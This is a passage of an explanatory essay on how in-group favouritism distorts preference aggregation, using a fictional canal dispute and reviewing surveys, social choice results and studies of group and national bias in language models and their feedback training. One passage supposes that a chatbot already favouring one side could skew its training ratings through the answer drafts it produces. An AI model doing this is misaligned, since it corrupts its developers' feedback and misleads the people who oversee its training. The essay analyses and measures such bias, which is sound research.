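The absence of war doesn't show that people care about outsiders. The Copper Inuit are a standard example of a peaceful society, but 500 miles of barren coast separated them from their nearest neighbours. The Semai of Malaysia rarely fight outsiders, apparently because they fear losing. War is also poor evidence of general hostility, because one or two people in a small society can organise a raid without telling everyone else, while peace requires nearly everybody to hold back. If a few young Northerners sabotage a Southern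 sluice gate, we learn little about the other Northerners' λ.

### Fairness without a personal tie

Some comparative studies measure how people treat someone they have no connection with. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports the results of sharing games in 15 societies, including foragers, herders and wage earners. People made more equal offers where households bought a larger share of their food and where more people followed a world religion. But the recipients were anonymous members of the same community, so the results are evidence about fairness to unknown people, not about fairness to out-groups.

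Two later projects tested whether people would bend a rule to help their own community. A player gets some coins and two cups, one for somebody local and one for somebody far away. For each coin, the player silently picks a cup and rolls a die, which decides whether the coin goes into that cup or the other one. Nobody else knows the player's choice, so cheating is easy, but over many rolls an honest player puts about half the coins in each cup.

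*Impartial Institutions, Pathogen Stress and the Expanding Social Network* (Hruschka and colleagues, 2014) found that people in eight societies followed the rule more closely where government services were better and food was more secure. People who can rely on a clinic or a court have less need to stay on good terms with their neighbours. *Moralistic Gods, Supernatural Punishment and the Expansion of Human Sociality* (Purzycki and colleagues, 2016) found that people who believed in a more knowing and punishing god put more coins in the distant cup. Because that cup belonged to someone of the same religion, belief may have widened the in-group without removing its boundary.

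### A survey of 60 countries

The broadest evidence on how people divide money between insiders and strangers comes from Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden's *Universalism* (2025), a survey of 63,788 people in 60 countries with about 85% of the world's population. Interviewers asked each person to imagine dividing $1,000, scaled to local incomes, between two people with the same standard of living, without keeping any of it. In two questions, one recipient was a relative, friend, neighbour, fellow believer or member of the same ethnic group, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. In the third, one was a random compatriot and the other was a random person from anywhere in the world.

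About 26% of respondents always split equally between the closer and the more distant person, and 17% gave the more distant person at most a fifth. National averages for the more distant person's share ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. People favoured family most, and favoured fellow believers and members of their ethnic group much less. They favoured compatriots over foreigners quite strongly, even though a random compatriot is also a stranger.

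Cappelen and colleagues found that people in richer countries tended to be slightly less universalist (a correlation of −0.24 with income per head), whereas some psychologists had expected them to be unusually universalist. The tendency came entirely from the questions about people in the same country. Graduates and city dwellers were more universalist than their compatriots only in the West, and in poorer countries graduates were less universalist.

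The wording of the question made surprisingly little difference. Respondents gave insiders about 63% on average, and the half who were asked what they thought was morally right gave them only 0.6 percentage points less than the other half did. Asking respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people had no detectable effect. So asking for moral judgements instead of preferences would probably do little to make people's answers impartial.

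These shares can be turned into a rough λ. If a recipient's benefit rises with the logarithm of the money, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the last, the best split satisfies

λ = (stranger's share) ÷ (insider's share)

The overall average of 37% gives a λ of 0.59. The lowest national averages give 0.35, and Ethiopia's gives 0.85. Of these three values, only Ethiopia's is above 0.75, the level at which a Northerner would oppose the canal. But the formula is sensitive to how quickly extra money loses its value. If it loses value twice as quickly, 37% implies a λ of 0.34, and if it does so half as quickly, 0.77. Many people may also split money equally out of habit, without weighing anyone's benefit.

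### Why the game found less variation

Differences between countries accounted for 8.4% of the variation between individuals in the survey, compared with about 1% in the 42-nation game. The type of decision may explain part of this gap, as Romano and colleagues suggest for similar discrepancies. Selfishness and guesses about the partner affected every choice in their game, whereas survey respondents had nothing to gain and chose directly between an insider and an outsider, which makes favouritism easier to see. The game's players also came from online panels and may resemble one another more than the survey respondents, who were interviewed by telephone.

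The survey covered relatives, neighbours and nationality. Answers to its question about foreigners varied between countries slightly more than answers to the domestic questions, so family customs can't be the whole explanation.

The contrast is also smaller than it looks. On the question about foreigners, the average share was 12.5 points short of an equal split, and the standard deviation between countries was 5.3 points, or 42% of the average bias. In the game, the average bias was 0.22 and the standard deviation between countries was about 0.09, which is also roughly 42%, though some of that variation is sampling error. Countries differed a lot relative to the average bias in both studies, but in the game the bias was tiny compared with the differences between individuals. Nigeria and Peru were among the least biased countries in both studies, and China was among the most biased, but Venezuela,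 the most biased in the game, was in the middle of the survey.

### Is the measure sound?

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, object to how these questions define the recipients. They mainly criticise the original American version by Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021), in *Moral Universalism*, which told respondents to assume that both people had the same income. A dollar buys more in Ethiopia than in the United States, so someone might give the American more just to even out what the two can buy. Two people with the same income may also differ in wealth or in rank among their neighbours. The 60-country survey specified the same standard of living instead, which avoids much of this problem, although a person with an American standard of living would still rank higher in Uganda than in Ohio.

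Their other objection does apply to the 60-country survey. About 70% of Americans are Christian, so when a Christian splits money between a fellow Christian and a random American, the random American is probably Christian too. Suppose she gives Christians a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. The random American then has an expected weight of 0.7 and, under the logarithmic formula, would get 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 41% of the money. She would look more universalist than the average respondent despite having no concern for non-Christians. In a country where 95% of people share a religion, the same attitude would produce a nearly equal split.

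This probably explains part of the even-handedness towards fellow believers and members of the same ethnic group. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne acknowledge that the problem mostly doesn't affect the question about foreigners, because few countries have a large share of the world's people. They also leave open whether better wording would change the results.

### Kinship, irrigation and democracy

One popular explanation for national differences is family structure. *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (Enke, 2019) and *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (Schulz et al., 2019) connect narrow moral concern with tight extended families. People who farm, trade and marry among relatives benefit from being loyal to them. Schulz and colleagues add that the medieval Western Church broke up such networks in Europe, which left people more dependent on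 strangers.

The survey gives this some support. After adjusting for national income, Cappelen and colleagues found less universalism in countries with tighter ancestral kinship (a correlation of −0.42) and more cousin marriage (−0.44), and more universalism in countries with a larger share of Christians (0.55). Without the adjustment, the correlation with kinship tightness falls to −0.18, which could easily be chance. The 42-nation game showed no link between national bias and either kinship or historical exposure to the Western Church, although people in nations with more exposure gave more to everyone. Kinship may well matter, but comparing a few dozen countries with intertwined histories can't establish that it is the cause.

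Irrigation has a similar correlation (−0.38). The theory is that farmers who build and maintain canals together depend heavily on their neighbours, and so become loyal to them in particular. If this is right, universalists are likely to be scarce in river basins.

Living under democracy might widen people's concern for others, since citizens who choose leaders together have a reason to treat one another as equals. To test this, Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups within countries, because young and old people have often spent different shares of their lives under democracy. Each extra point of average lifetime democracy, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with giving 0.38 percentage points more to the distant recipient. Migrants from more democratic countries also treated insiders and strangers in their new country more equally, but not compatriots and foreigners.

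The age-group result depends on a correction to the data. Some respondents consistently gave more to strangers than to insiders, but those who gave strangers the most were less likely to report having recently helped one. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these answers had been recorded backwards, and they reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents. Most of their findings hold without the correction, but the link with lifetime democracy is no longer statistically significant.

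Universalists were more likely to support redistribution, immigration and aid to the foreign poor, and less likely to want a strong military. These links were about twice as strong in rich Western countries as in rich countries elsewhere, and they were weak in poorer countries. A rule that rewards universalism may therefore look partisan in Germany but not in Ghana.

### Choosing the groups

Anyone who designs an aggregation rule around groups has to decide what counts as a group. Pisor and Ross, in *Parochial altruism*, argue that researchers need to examine their assumptions about this, and a voting rule depends on such assumptions just as much. The 60–40 example has had two groups so far, but the North might consist of two rival towns of 30 people each, and the South of two towns of 20.

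Suppose everyone's λ is 0 and the river assistant adds up all-things-considered preferences. Each Northerner still gains 1 from the canal and each Southerner still loses 2. Only the boundaries of people's concern change.

| Whom people count as their own | Northerners' total | Southerners' total | Sum | Canal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North and South | 60 × 60 = 3,600 | 40 × −80 = −3,200 | +400 | Built |
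| Two Northern towns, one South | 60 × 30 = 1,800 | 40 × −80 = −3,200 | −1,400 | Rejected |
| Two Northern towns, two Southern towns | 60 × 30 = 1,800 | 40 × −40 = −1,600 | +200 | Built |
| The whole basin | 60 × −20 = −1,200 | 40 × −20 = −800 | −2,000 | Rejected |

A quarrel between the Northern towns would stop the canal, and it would go ahead again if the South quarrelled too, even though neither quarrel changes how the canal affects anyone. If people identify with groups the way the Nuer did, the assistant could get a different answer after a local football match than after a dispute with another basin.

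Fixing the groups in advance would make the result more stable, but someone has to choose them. North and South are equal on a council if each gets one seat, but if every town gets a seat and only the North has split into two towns, the North has a majority. The South then has a reason to claim a long-standing division of its own. A fixed list also handles overlaps badly. A Northern woman with a Southern husband and a fishing boat on the lake has ties to all three groups, but she has to choose one if she can only be listed once.

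Making minimal groups more prominent can bring out bias, so an assistant that begins by asking people whether they are Northerners or Southerners could lower the λ it is trying to measure.

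## What happens when such preferences are simply added up?

If the river assistant adds up what everyone wants, members of large groups count for more than members of small ones. This happens even if nobody is hostile and the assistant treats every voter alike, because a member of a large group has more people who care about her.

To see how much more, suppose there are still 60 Northerners and 40 Southerners, and each voter values an option at their own group's total gain plus λ times the other group's.

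### How much each person counts

Take one Northerner's harvest. All 60 Northerners, including her, count it at full value, and the 40 Southerners count it at λ, so the sum gives it a weight of 60 + 40λ. By the same reasoning, a Southerner's harvest gets 40 + 60λ. With N voters, each member of a group g with n_g voters gets a weight of

n_g + λ(N − n_g)

The fishing families have no vote and belong to neither group, so each of them gets a weight of λN. The last column of the table is the sum of everyone's values for the canal, which gives each Northerner a gain of 1 and each Southerner a loss of 2.

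| λ | Weight of a Northerner | Weight of a Southerner | Weight of a fisher with no vote | Total for the canal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | −2,000 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 70 | 50 | −800 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 46 | 10 | +160 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | +400 |
| −0.5 | 40 | 10 | −50 | +1,600 |

At λ = 0 a person's weight is the size of her group, so a group's total influence grows with the square of its size. The North has 1.5 times as many people as the South, so it has 2.25 times the influence. This is also why a quarrel between two Northern towns could stop the canal. The quarrel cut each Northerner's weight from 60 to 30.

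Smaller minorities do worse. If the split were 90 to 10, the weights at λ = 0.5 would be 95 and 55. But for λ between 0 and 1, no voter can count more than 1/λ times as much as another, so the gap at λ = 0.5 is at most a factor of two, while at λ = 0 it has no limit.

Hostility is most dangerous for people without a vote. A Southerner keeps positive weight until λ falls below −2/3, because other Southerners still count her at full value. No voter counts the fishing families at full value, so at any λ below 0 the assistant would treat harm to them as a benefit.

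### When does the canal go ahead?

The total for the canal is

60 × (60 + 40λ) − 80 × (40 + 60λ) = 400 − 2,400λ

which is positive when λ is below 1/6. A majority vote approves the canal whenever λ is below 3/4. At the values of λ estimated from the Michigan experiment and from the average answer in the 60-country survey, all between 0.53 and 0.68, a vote would build the canal and a sum would reject it.

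Adding is a good deal safer than voting here. At the survey's λ of 0.59, a Northerner counts about 84 and a Southerner about 75, a gap that would change the decision only if the gains and losses were close. The canal does net harm if each Southerner loses more than 1.5. At λ = 0.5, adding wrongly favors the canal for losses between 1.5 and about 1.7, while a majority would approve it for losses of up to 3. A fisher, who has no vote, counts only 59 at λ = 0.59, so lacking a vote lowers a person's weight more than being in the minority does.

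The sum would correctly reject the canal if everyone were completely selfish, because adding up their preferences would then be the same as adding up welfare. It would also reject the canal if everyone were impartial. The error arises when people care about others in their own group but not about anyone outside it.

The formula assumes that people value a fellow group member's gain as much as their own, which is generous. But the canal still passes, just barely, even if they value it at only 5% of their own and give outsiders nothing, because each Northerner has 59 others who care about her a little and each Southerner has only 39.

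Povey (2014), in *The Limits to Altruism*, describes a similar effect in politics. Altruism within a nation, trade union or business lobby can help its members act together, and they may then raise their own welfare at everyone else's expense. When the assistant acts on the sum of people's preferences, group members can gain this advantage without organising, just by caring about one another.

### Giving every voter the same total

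One might object that a Northerner who cares fully about 60 people has more influence on the total than a Southerner who cares about 40. Scaling each voter's weights to sum to one would correct this. With λ = 0, each Northerner then gives a weight of 1/60 to each Northerner, and each Southerner gives 1/40 to each Southerner. Each person therefore receives a total weight of 1, and the total for the canal is again −20.

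Salehi-Abari and Boutilier (2014), in *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks*, use this kind of scaling for groups of friends or neighbours who have to agree on one option. Each person divides one unit of concern among themselves and the people they know, and a person's weight in the decision is the sum of what everyone gives them. Popular people therefore get more say, even though everyone has the same amount to give. In an example with four people, two prefer option a, one prefers option b and one prefers option c. Option a wins a simple count, but option b wins under the weights because its one supporter receives 1.5 units of concern, while the two supporters of option a receive 1.1 between them.

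Scaling also doesn't restore full equality at intermediate values of λ. At λ = 0.5, a Northerner counts about 1.04 and a Southerner about 0.95, which is closer to equal than the unscaled 80 to 70.

The result depends on what the assistant scales. Economists have studied relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's values so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. If the only outcomes are building the canal and not building it, this is the same as a majority vote, and the canal passes at any λ below 3/4.

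### Why impartial groups lose

So far both groups have had the same λ. Suppose instead that the Northerners care only about the North (λ = 0), while the Southerners are impartial (λ = 1). A Northerner now gets full weight from all 100 voters, and a Southerner gets it only from the 40 Southerners.

| Who is parochial? | Northerner and Southerner, unscaled | Northerner and Southerner, scaled |
|---|---|---|
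| Nobody | 100 and 100 | 1 and 1 |
| Only the North | 100 and 40 | 1.4 and 0.4 |
| Only the South | 60 and 100 | 0.6 and 1.6 |
| Both | 60 and 40 | 1 and 1 |

Without scaling, a Northerner counts 2.5 times as much as a Southerner. Scaling raises the ratio to 3.5, even though it was supposed to help the smaller group. This happens because an impartial Southerner divides her one unit among all 100 people, so 60% of it goes to Northerners, while a Northerner gives the whole unit to Northerners. In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Mori (2026) argues more generally about relative utilitarianism that once a rule rescales people's utilities, its comparison of any two people depends on how much everyone else cares about others.

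The Southerners can lose by being fair. Suppose a larger canal would still bring each Northerner 1 but make each Southerner lose 3, for a net loss of 60. If both groups are parochial, the unscaled total is 3,600 − 4,800 = −1,200, and the assistant rejects the canal. If the Southerners become impartial, the total is 6,000 − 4,800 = +1,200, and the assistant builds it. The Southerners have become better people by most standards, but they and the basin as a whole are worse off.

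Each group therefore gets more relative weight by being parochial, whatever the other group does. If the assistant relies on what people report, seeming parochial is enough. Hostility gives a group even more relative weight than indifference. Even a Southerner who wants only what is best for the whole basin has a reason to misreport. If the Northerners have a λ of 0, the two groups count equally in the unscaled sum only when the Southerners report a λ of −0.5, so impartial Southerners would have to pretend to be hostile to get an impartial decision.

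With scaling, if the North and South both went from impartial to parochial in a contest of this kind, each voter would still have a weight of 1. But the fishing families, who counted as much as anyone at the start, would end up counting for nothing.

The penalty grows much larger if people care about one another's overall satisfaction instead of their direct gains, a case Salehi-Abari and Boutilier also model. My satisfaction then depends partly on yours, which depends on that of the people you care about, and so on. Under this model, c wins in their four-person example, although only one person prefers it. In the basin with a parochial North and an impartial South, a Northerner counts 101 times as much as a Southerner.

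An impartial Southerner wants Northerners to be satisfied, and only Northern gains satisfy them. Her concern for fellow Southerners also leads her to favour Northern gains, since they too want Northerners to be satisfied. Only a hundredth of her concern is for her own harvest, so she favours the canal even though it damages that harvest. Few people are this self-effacing, but an assistant that asks "would you be happy if your neighbours were happy?" could learn something quite different from one that asks about harvests.

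### Altruism in cost-benefit analysis

Economists faced a version of this problem when they used surveys to value public projects. A cost-benefit analysis adds up what people would pay for a project and compares the total with its cost. Economists had to decide whether that total should include what people would pay for their neighbours' benefit as well as their own.

The amounts can be large. Viscusi, Magat and Forrest asked residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce a health hazard. On average, people would pay about five times as much to reduce it for the whole state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much for the whole country. The rest of the country has more than 30 times as many people as North Carolina, but including them added only a quarter as much as including fellow North Carolinians. Taken literally, this implies a λ below 0.01. More likely,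 people answering such questions give little thought to how many others would benefit. Either way, the sum of these answers would mostly reflect concern for people nearby.

Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, argued for leaving sympathy out because including it counts the same benefit twice, an objection the philosopher Ronald Dworkin also made to utilitarianism. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, shows how this mistake can happen using two friends, Alice and Bob, who can rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. The flat has a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and another $50 for the other's enjoyment of theirs. These amounts add up to $300, so the larger flat appears to be worth the extra rent.

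But if they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Both lose $25, and each is also sorry about the other's loss. The $300 includes each person's concern for the other's benefits but not for the other's costs. If the analyst includes both, the flat is worth taking only when the extra rent is below $200, the same answer as if Alice and Bob were selfish.

Double counting did no harm in that last calculation because it applied equally to Alice and Bob, whose gains and losses all counted 1.5 times. The same is true in the basin at λ = 1, where each person's interests count 100 times. At λ = 0 the repeat counting is unequal, which is why the canal passes.

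Bergstrom gives conditions under which private values, meaning what each person would pay for their own benefit alone, are enough to justify a project. People must be "purely altruistic", meaning that they want anyone they care about to do well by that person's own lights, and they don't mind anyone doing better. If the private values add up to more than the cost, the cost can be shared so that nobody is worse off. Since nobody minds anyone else's gain, everybody can accept the project.

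This argument works even when concern stops at the group, because a person with λ = 0 is indifferent to outsiders' gains, which satisfies the condition. Suppose a smaller canal costs each Southerner only 1 and still brings each Northerner 1. The private values total +20, and if each Northerner pays 0.8 into a fund that gives each Southerner 1.2, everyone gains 0.2.

The test shows only that such a payment is possible. Impartial Northerners might pay willingly, but Northerners with a λ of 0 would rather build the canal and keep the money. John Hicks, who helped to develop this approach, warned that reforms without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims". The less Northerners care about outsiders, the more the South needs an enforceable promise of payment before construction begins.

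The argument fails if the groups are hostile to each other. Suppose the well would give each Southerner a benefit of 1 and take nothing from the North. If λ is −0.5 on both sides, each Northerner values the well at −20. The Southerners could buy the Northerners' consent, but they would be paying them for their spite, and it would take at least 0.22 per Northerner, which adds up to about a third of the South's total gain.

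Counting only private values can also be too strict a test. Suppose a project costs a rich farmer $10 and brings her poor cousin $8. She may like the project because she cares about him, but its private values total −$2. Giving him $9 instead would leave both of them better off. Bergstrom therefore assumes that people have already made all the transfers that everyone would welcome. With that assumption, and some standard ones about diminishing returns, he proves that expanding a public good can't benefit everyone if the private value of a little more of it is less than its cost.

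People sometimes care about only one part of another person's life. If Alice and Bob each want the other to have a lounge but don't mind the extra rent the other pays for it, each gets $150 of value for $125, and the flat is worth taking at $250. Jones-Lee found that when people care specifically about others' safety, the right figure lies between the private total and the full altruistic one. *The Value of Human Life* argues that governments should count this kind of concern when deciding how much to spend on saving lives.

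Some economists also object to leaving sympathy out. Hanemann argued against Milgrom that an altruistic reason for valuing something is as legitimate as any other. Fehr and Charness, whom *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes, think it makes little sense to design policy as if everyone cared only about their own consumption. I find this persuasive when people are kind, but *What is the general Welfare?* also notes that some people may want more inequality. An analyst who counts concern for others because it is sincere has no obvious reason to leave out sincere ill will.

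### Who decides what a person is worth?

At λ = 0 a Northerner has a weight of 60, of which 1 comes from herself and 59 from her fellow Northerners. In a country of millions her own contribution would be negligible. According to Mori, Eden and Piacquadio (2026) prove something similar for a broad class of rules. If a rule always responds to people's full preferences, including those about others, its outcome depends almost entirely on what people want for others rather than for themselves.

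Mori starts from the opposite principle, that society should defer to a person when a decision affects only them. Given some technical assumptions, the only rules that do this add up people's preferences about their own lives. What people want for others can affect only how much weight each person gets.

To set the weights, Mori proposes asking how much each voter values one person relative to another and taking the geometric mean of the n answers (the nth root of their product). At λ = 0.5 this makes a Northerner count 1.15 times as much as a Southerner, about the same as simple addition. At λ = 0.1 the ratio is 1.58, compared with 1.39 for addition, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 0. Mori acknowledges that the weights would then reflect people's prejudices, and that someone with many friends or a large family could count for more than someone without them.

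### Where the model is too simple

The formula uses one λ for all outsiders, which hides some possible bad outcomes. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998), in *The Value of Limited Altruism*, study a group that makes a decision affecting everyone. Giving another group more weight never lowers total welfare if it is the only other group, but can lower it if there are two or more.

Suppose the Northerners alone decide whether to build a dam. The North would lose 30, the South would gain 40 and the fishing families would lose 30, for a net loss of 20. Northerners who ignore the families reject the dam while their λ for the South is below 0.75, because of the North's own loss. If their λ for the South rises above 0.75 and they still ignore the families, they build it.

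The unscaled sum depends only on each group's average λ, so it doesn't matter if voters in the same group have different values. A North of 42 impartial people and 18 who care nothing for the South votes differently on the canal from a North where everyone has a λ of 0.7, but both give the same total.

A harder problem is that the formula assumes a gain of 1 means the same for everyone. If the assistant measures gains in money and the Southerners are poor, they may be willing to pay only half as much as a Northerner to avoid the same hardship. Their loss of 2 is then counted as a loss of 1, and the canal is approved even if everybody is impartial.

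The formula also treats the groups as fixed, although people can gain weight by persuading others to accept them as members of their group. At λ = 0, the fishing families have no weight. If they could persuade the Southerners to think of them as Southerners, each family member would have a weight of 40, the same as any other Southerner, even though they would still have no vote.

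## Do today's AI systems inherit in-group weighting?

An AI system could pick up group bias from its training text, from the people who rate its answers, or from a prompt that assigns it a side. Researchers have found some bias at each point, though the newest models show very little in the simplest tests. Ratings are the easiest place to start because how they combine people's preferences is well understood.

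### Why ratings work like an election

To turn ratings into scores, developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the raters' choices. If an answer wins more comparisons than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, so at the best fit every answer's predicted win rate equals its actual rate. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank answers by how often they win. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is the Borda ranking, at least when there are plenty of comparisons and each answer can have its own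 score.

Suppose the raters are the 60 Northerners and 40 Southerners, and the question is about the smaller canal, from which each Northerner gains 1 and each Southerner loses 1. The chatbot drafts three answers: build it, build it and compensate the South, or don't build it. Northerners who care only about the North prefer them in that order. Southerners rank the uncompensated canal last, and they prefer the compensated canal to no canal only if they trust the North to pay. The table shows how often each answer beats the other two, on average.

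| Answer | Southerners distrust the North | Southerners trust the North |
|---|---|---|
| Build it | 60% | 60% |
| Build it and compensate the South | 50% | 70% |
| Don't build it | 40% | 20% |

In the first column, the answer that ignores the South ranks first. In the second, the compromise wins, although 60% of raters prefer building without compensation. Borda favours answers with broad support, so a minority can do well if it likes a compromise that the majority finds tolerable.

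This protection is fragile. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. Answers then rank by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, and "build it" comes first in both columns. Near-duplicate answers can also change the result, and chatbots tend to produce many of them. If the drafts in the second column include four wordings of "build it" and one of each alternative, every version of "build it" wins 54% of its comparisons and the compromise wins 52%. A chatbot that already favours the North could therefore skew the vote through the answers it drafts.

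Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because they use the same parameters to score all of them. This can violate even the Pareto principle. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for a simple kind of reward model, an answer that every rater prefers to another can get the lower score.

### What the ratings leave out

A rater's choices don't show why she made them. In the canal example, a Northerner makes the same three choices whether her λ is 0 or 0.9. She might also make them because she believes the South has water to spare, or just because she finds one answer better written. A developer who wanted to correct for indifference to the South couldn't identify it from these ratings.

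Ratings also don't show how much people care. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers can look the same as one split evenly between passionate supporters and opponents. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person can distinguish these populations, and the time people take to choose may also help.

None of the raters come from the fishing families. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. An assistant that predicted the towns' ratings perfectly could achieve direct alignment but not social alignment, because it could still dry up the lake.

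### How much does a minority lose?

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier papers as evidence that training on pooled feedback can give minority groups too little weight. But it also analyzes a case where such training treats groups proportionally. If raters always choose the answer they prefer and are all equally likely to rate each question, the trained model has the same expected effect on people's welfare as following a rater picked at random. In that case, the South would get its way in 40% of disputes.

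This requires the model to choose answers with the probabilities that the scores imply, and developers can push it further towards the highest scores. When raters split 60–40 between two answers, the formula in Halpern and colleagues gives the majority a 60% share at an optimisation strength of 1, 69% at 2, 88% at 5 and 98% at 10. The minority's loss therefore depends heavily on this setting, which raters don't vote on.

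An earlier paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), used a different method, averaging people's moral views. It drew on 18 million choices made by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. The system estimates how much weight each person gives to features of the potential victims, such as their age, then averages these weights to decide new cases.

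Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that averaging people's weights gives a minority less than its proportional share of wins. They assumed two groups, each unanimous, and counted how often the minority got its way when the groups disagreed. By their formula, a 40% minority wins about 37% of disputes if the groups disagree on half of all cases, but only 26% if they disagree on five-sixths. If they disagree on everything, the minority wins none, because its weights cancel only part of the majority's and the average still matches the majority's preferences.

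The majority can make this worse by overstating its differences from the minority until the average matches what it really wants. When both groups report strategically, there isn't always a stable outcome, but whenever there is, the majority wins every dispute.

Real groups are less uniform, so these figures are only illustrative, but a follow-up using real Moral Machine data found a similar pattern. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) estimated each country's preferences separately and compared several ways of combining them. A single model trained on everyone's choices performed much like a vote in which the most popular option wins each round, which suggests that it leaned towards majority opinion.

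### Who gets asked?

In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's. They chose participants to resemble the country in age, gender, income and region. This is a better cross-section than the people who happen to do paid rating work, but it leaves out children and everyone outside the United States, whether they use chatbots or are only affected by them.

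Exercises with a wider reach have other gaps. The Moral Machine drew people from many countries, but they were volunteers who had found a website about self-driving cars. It left out people without internet access, even though such a car could hit them too.

How much people left out of the panel lose depends on how much the participants care about them. If an American panel had the λ of roughly 0.6 that the 60-country survey implies, and the developer added up the panellists' preferences, a foreigner would count about 60% as much as an American. But panellists who vote on principles may think less about their own group than people dividing money do, since a principle like "Be honest" is equally good for Americans and foreigners.

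### What models learn from text

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of human writing, and a model at this stage is called a base model. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 56 models, including some base models. Each model wrote 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and a second program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

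Overall, the odds that a model's sentence was positive were 93% higher if it began with "We are" rather than "They are", and the odds that it was negative were 115% higher if it began with "They are". In the human writing that developers use for training, the figures were 68% and 69%, and most models did not differ significantly from that human average. The published version of the study (Hu et al., 2025) extended the test to 77 models and again found human-like biases.

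To test whether training text causes the bias, Hu and colleagues trained several small models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. For these models, the first figure rose from 86% to 361% and the second from 82% to 550%. When they removed both the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the tweets given to one model, its bias fell to about its original level or lower. This is good evidence that models can learn group hostility from text, and that filtering the text can prevent much of it.

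Ordinary conversations show a similar pattern. Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* reports that, in two collections of real chats, models were 80% more likely to be positive about "we" and 57% more likely to be negative about "they". For users, the figures were 86% and 158%, so users were considerably harsher about outsiders than the models were.

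None of this is strong evidence about λ, because an assistant that allocates river water could write "They are always late with their payments" about the South and still give the South its full share.

### What later training changes

After learning from text, a chatbot goes through post-training, which includes example conversations, human ratings and safety training. This seems to soften how chatbots write about groups. In Hu and colleagues' test, models trained to follow instructions were less hostile to "they" than models of the same size without that training, though no less positive about "we". *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) reports that instruction training often narrowed the gap in tone between "we" and "they" sentences in Chinese too, but that gaps in toxic language were more persistent.

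Post-training may also add a national bias. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of seven small models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They gave each model a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked it to choose which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, so a consistent preference for one country was hard to attribute to the wording.

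Most of the base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven shifted towards the side of the company that made them. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18:1 in China's favour. Telling it to be neutral reduced its lean on the main question from about 22:1 to 4:1, which is still substantial. It even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland.

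However, Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China, and a six-to-one split among seven models could easily be chance. The title attributes the bias to humans, but Bladon and Bent acknowledge they can't tell which part of post-training is responsible. A company might get this result unintentionally while training for something else, such as when to refuse a question. Post-training might also have revealed a bias that was already in the base model.

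A larger test did not find the same pattern. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help in gaining power or taking it from someone. They swapped the nationalities of the user and the person affected and counted refusals. The direction of the bias did not depend on where the developer was based. Models from both countries were more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, but they favoured American users when nobody would lose power. Between America and its allies on one side and China and its allies on the other, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

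Both studies could be right. Bladon and Bent forced small models to pick a side, while Martorell and colleagues let mostly larger models answer freely. A model might favour one side without refusing to help the others. But the result from Martorell and colleagues makes it unsafe to assume that a chatbot favours its maker's country.

Some national leanings are large. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how models treated two countries when they swapped roles in hypothetical conflicts. Only 11% of results favoured Iran over Israel, and the shares favouring North Korea over South Korea and Russia over Ukraine were similar. The models come from neither Israel nor Ukraine, so loyalty to a home country is unlikely to explain this. The leanings may reflect the sympathies of the people who wrote or rated the models' text, or they may reflect the countries' past conduct, which many people would consider fair.

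### When the prompt supplies a side

A developer can also create group bias on purpose. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested models that were told to answer as a Chinese patriot. In one set of tests, in French, four models sided with China over Britain 84% to 100% of the time. Adding an instruction to avoid bias lowered one model's figure from 84% to 74% and left the other three unchanged. The models were following their instructions, as an agent negotiating for the upstream towns would.

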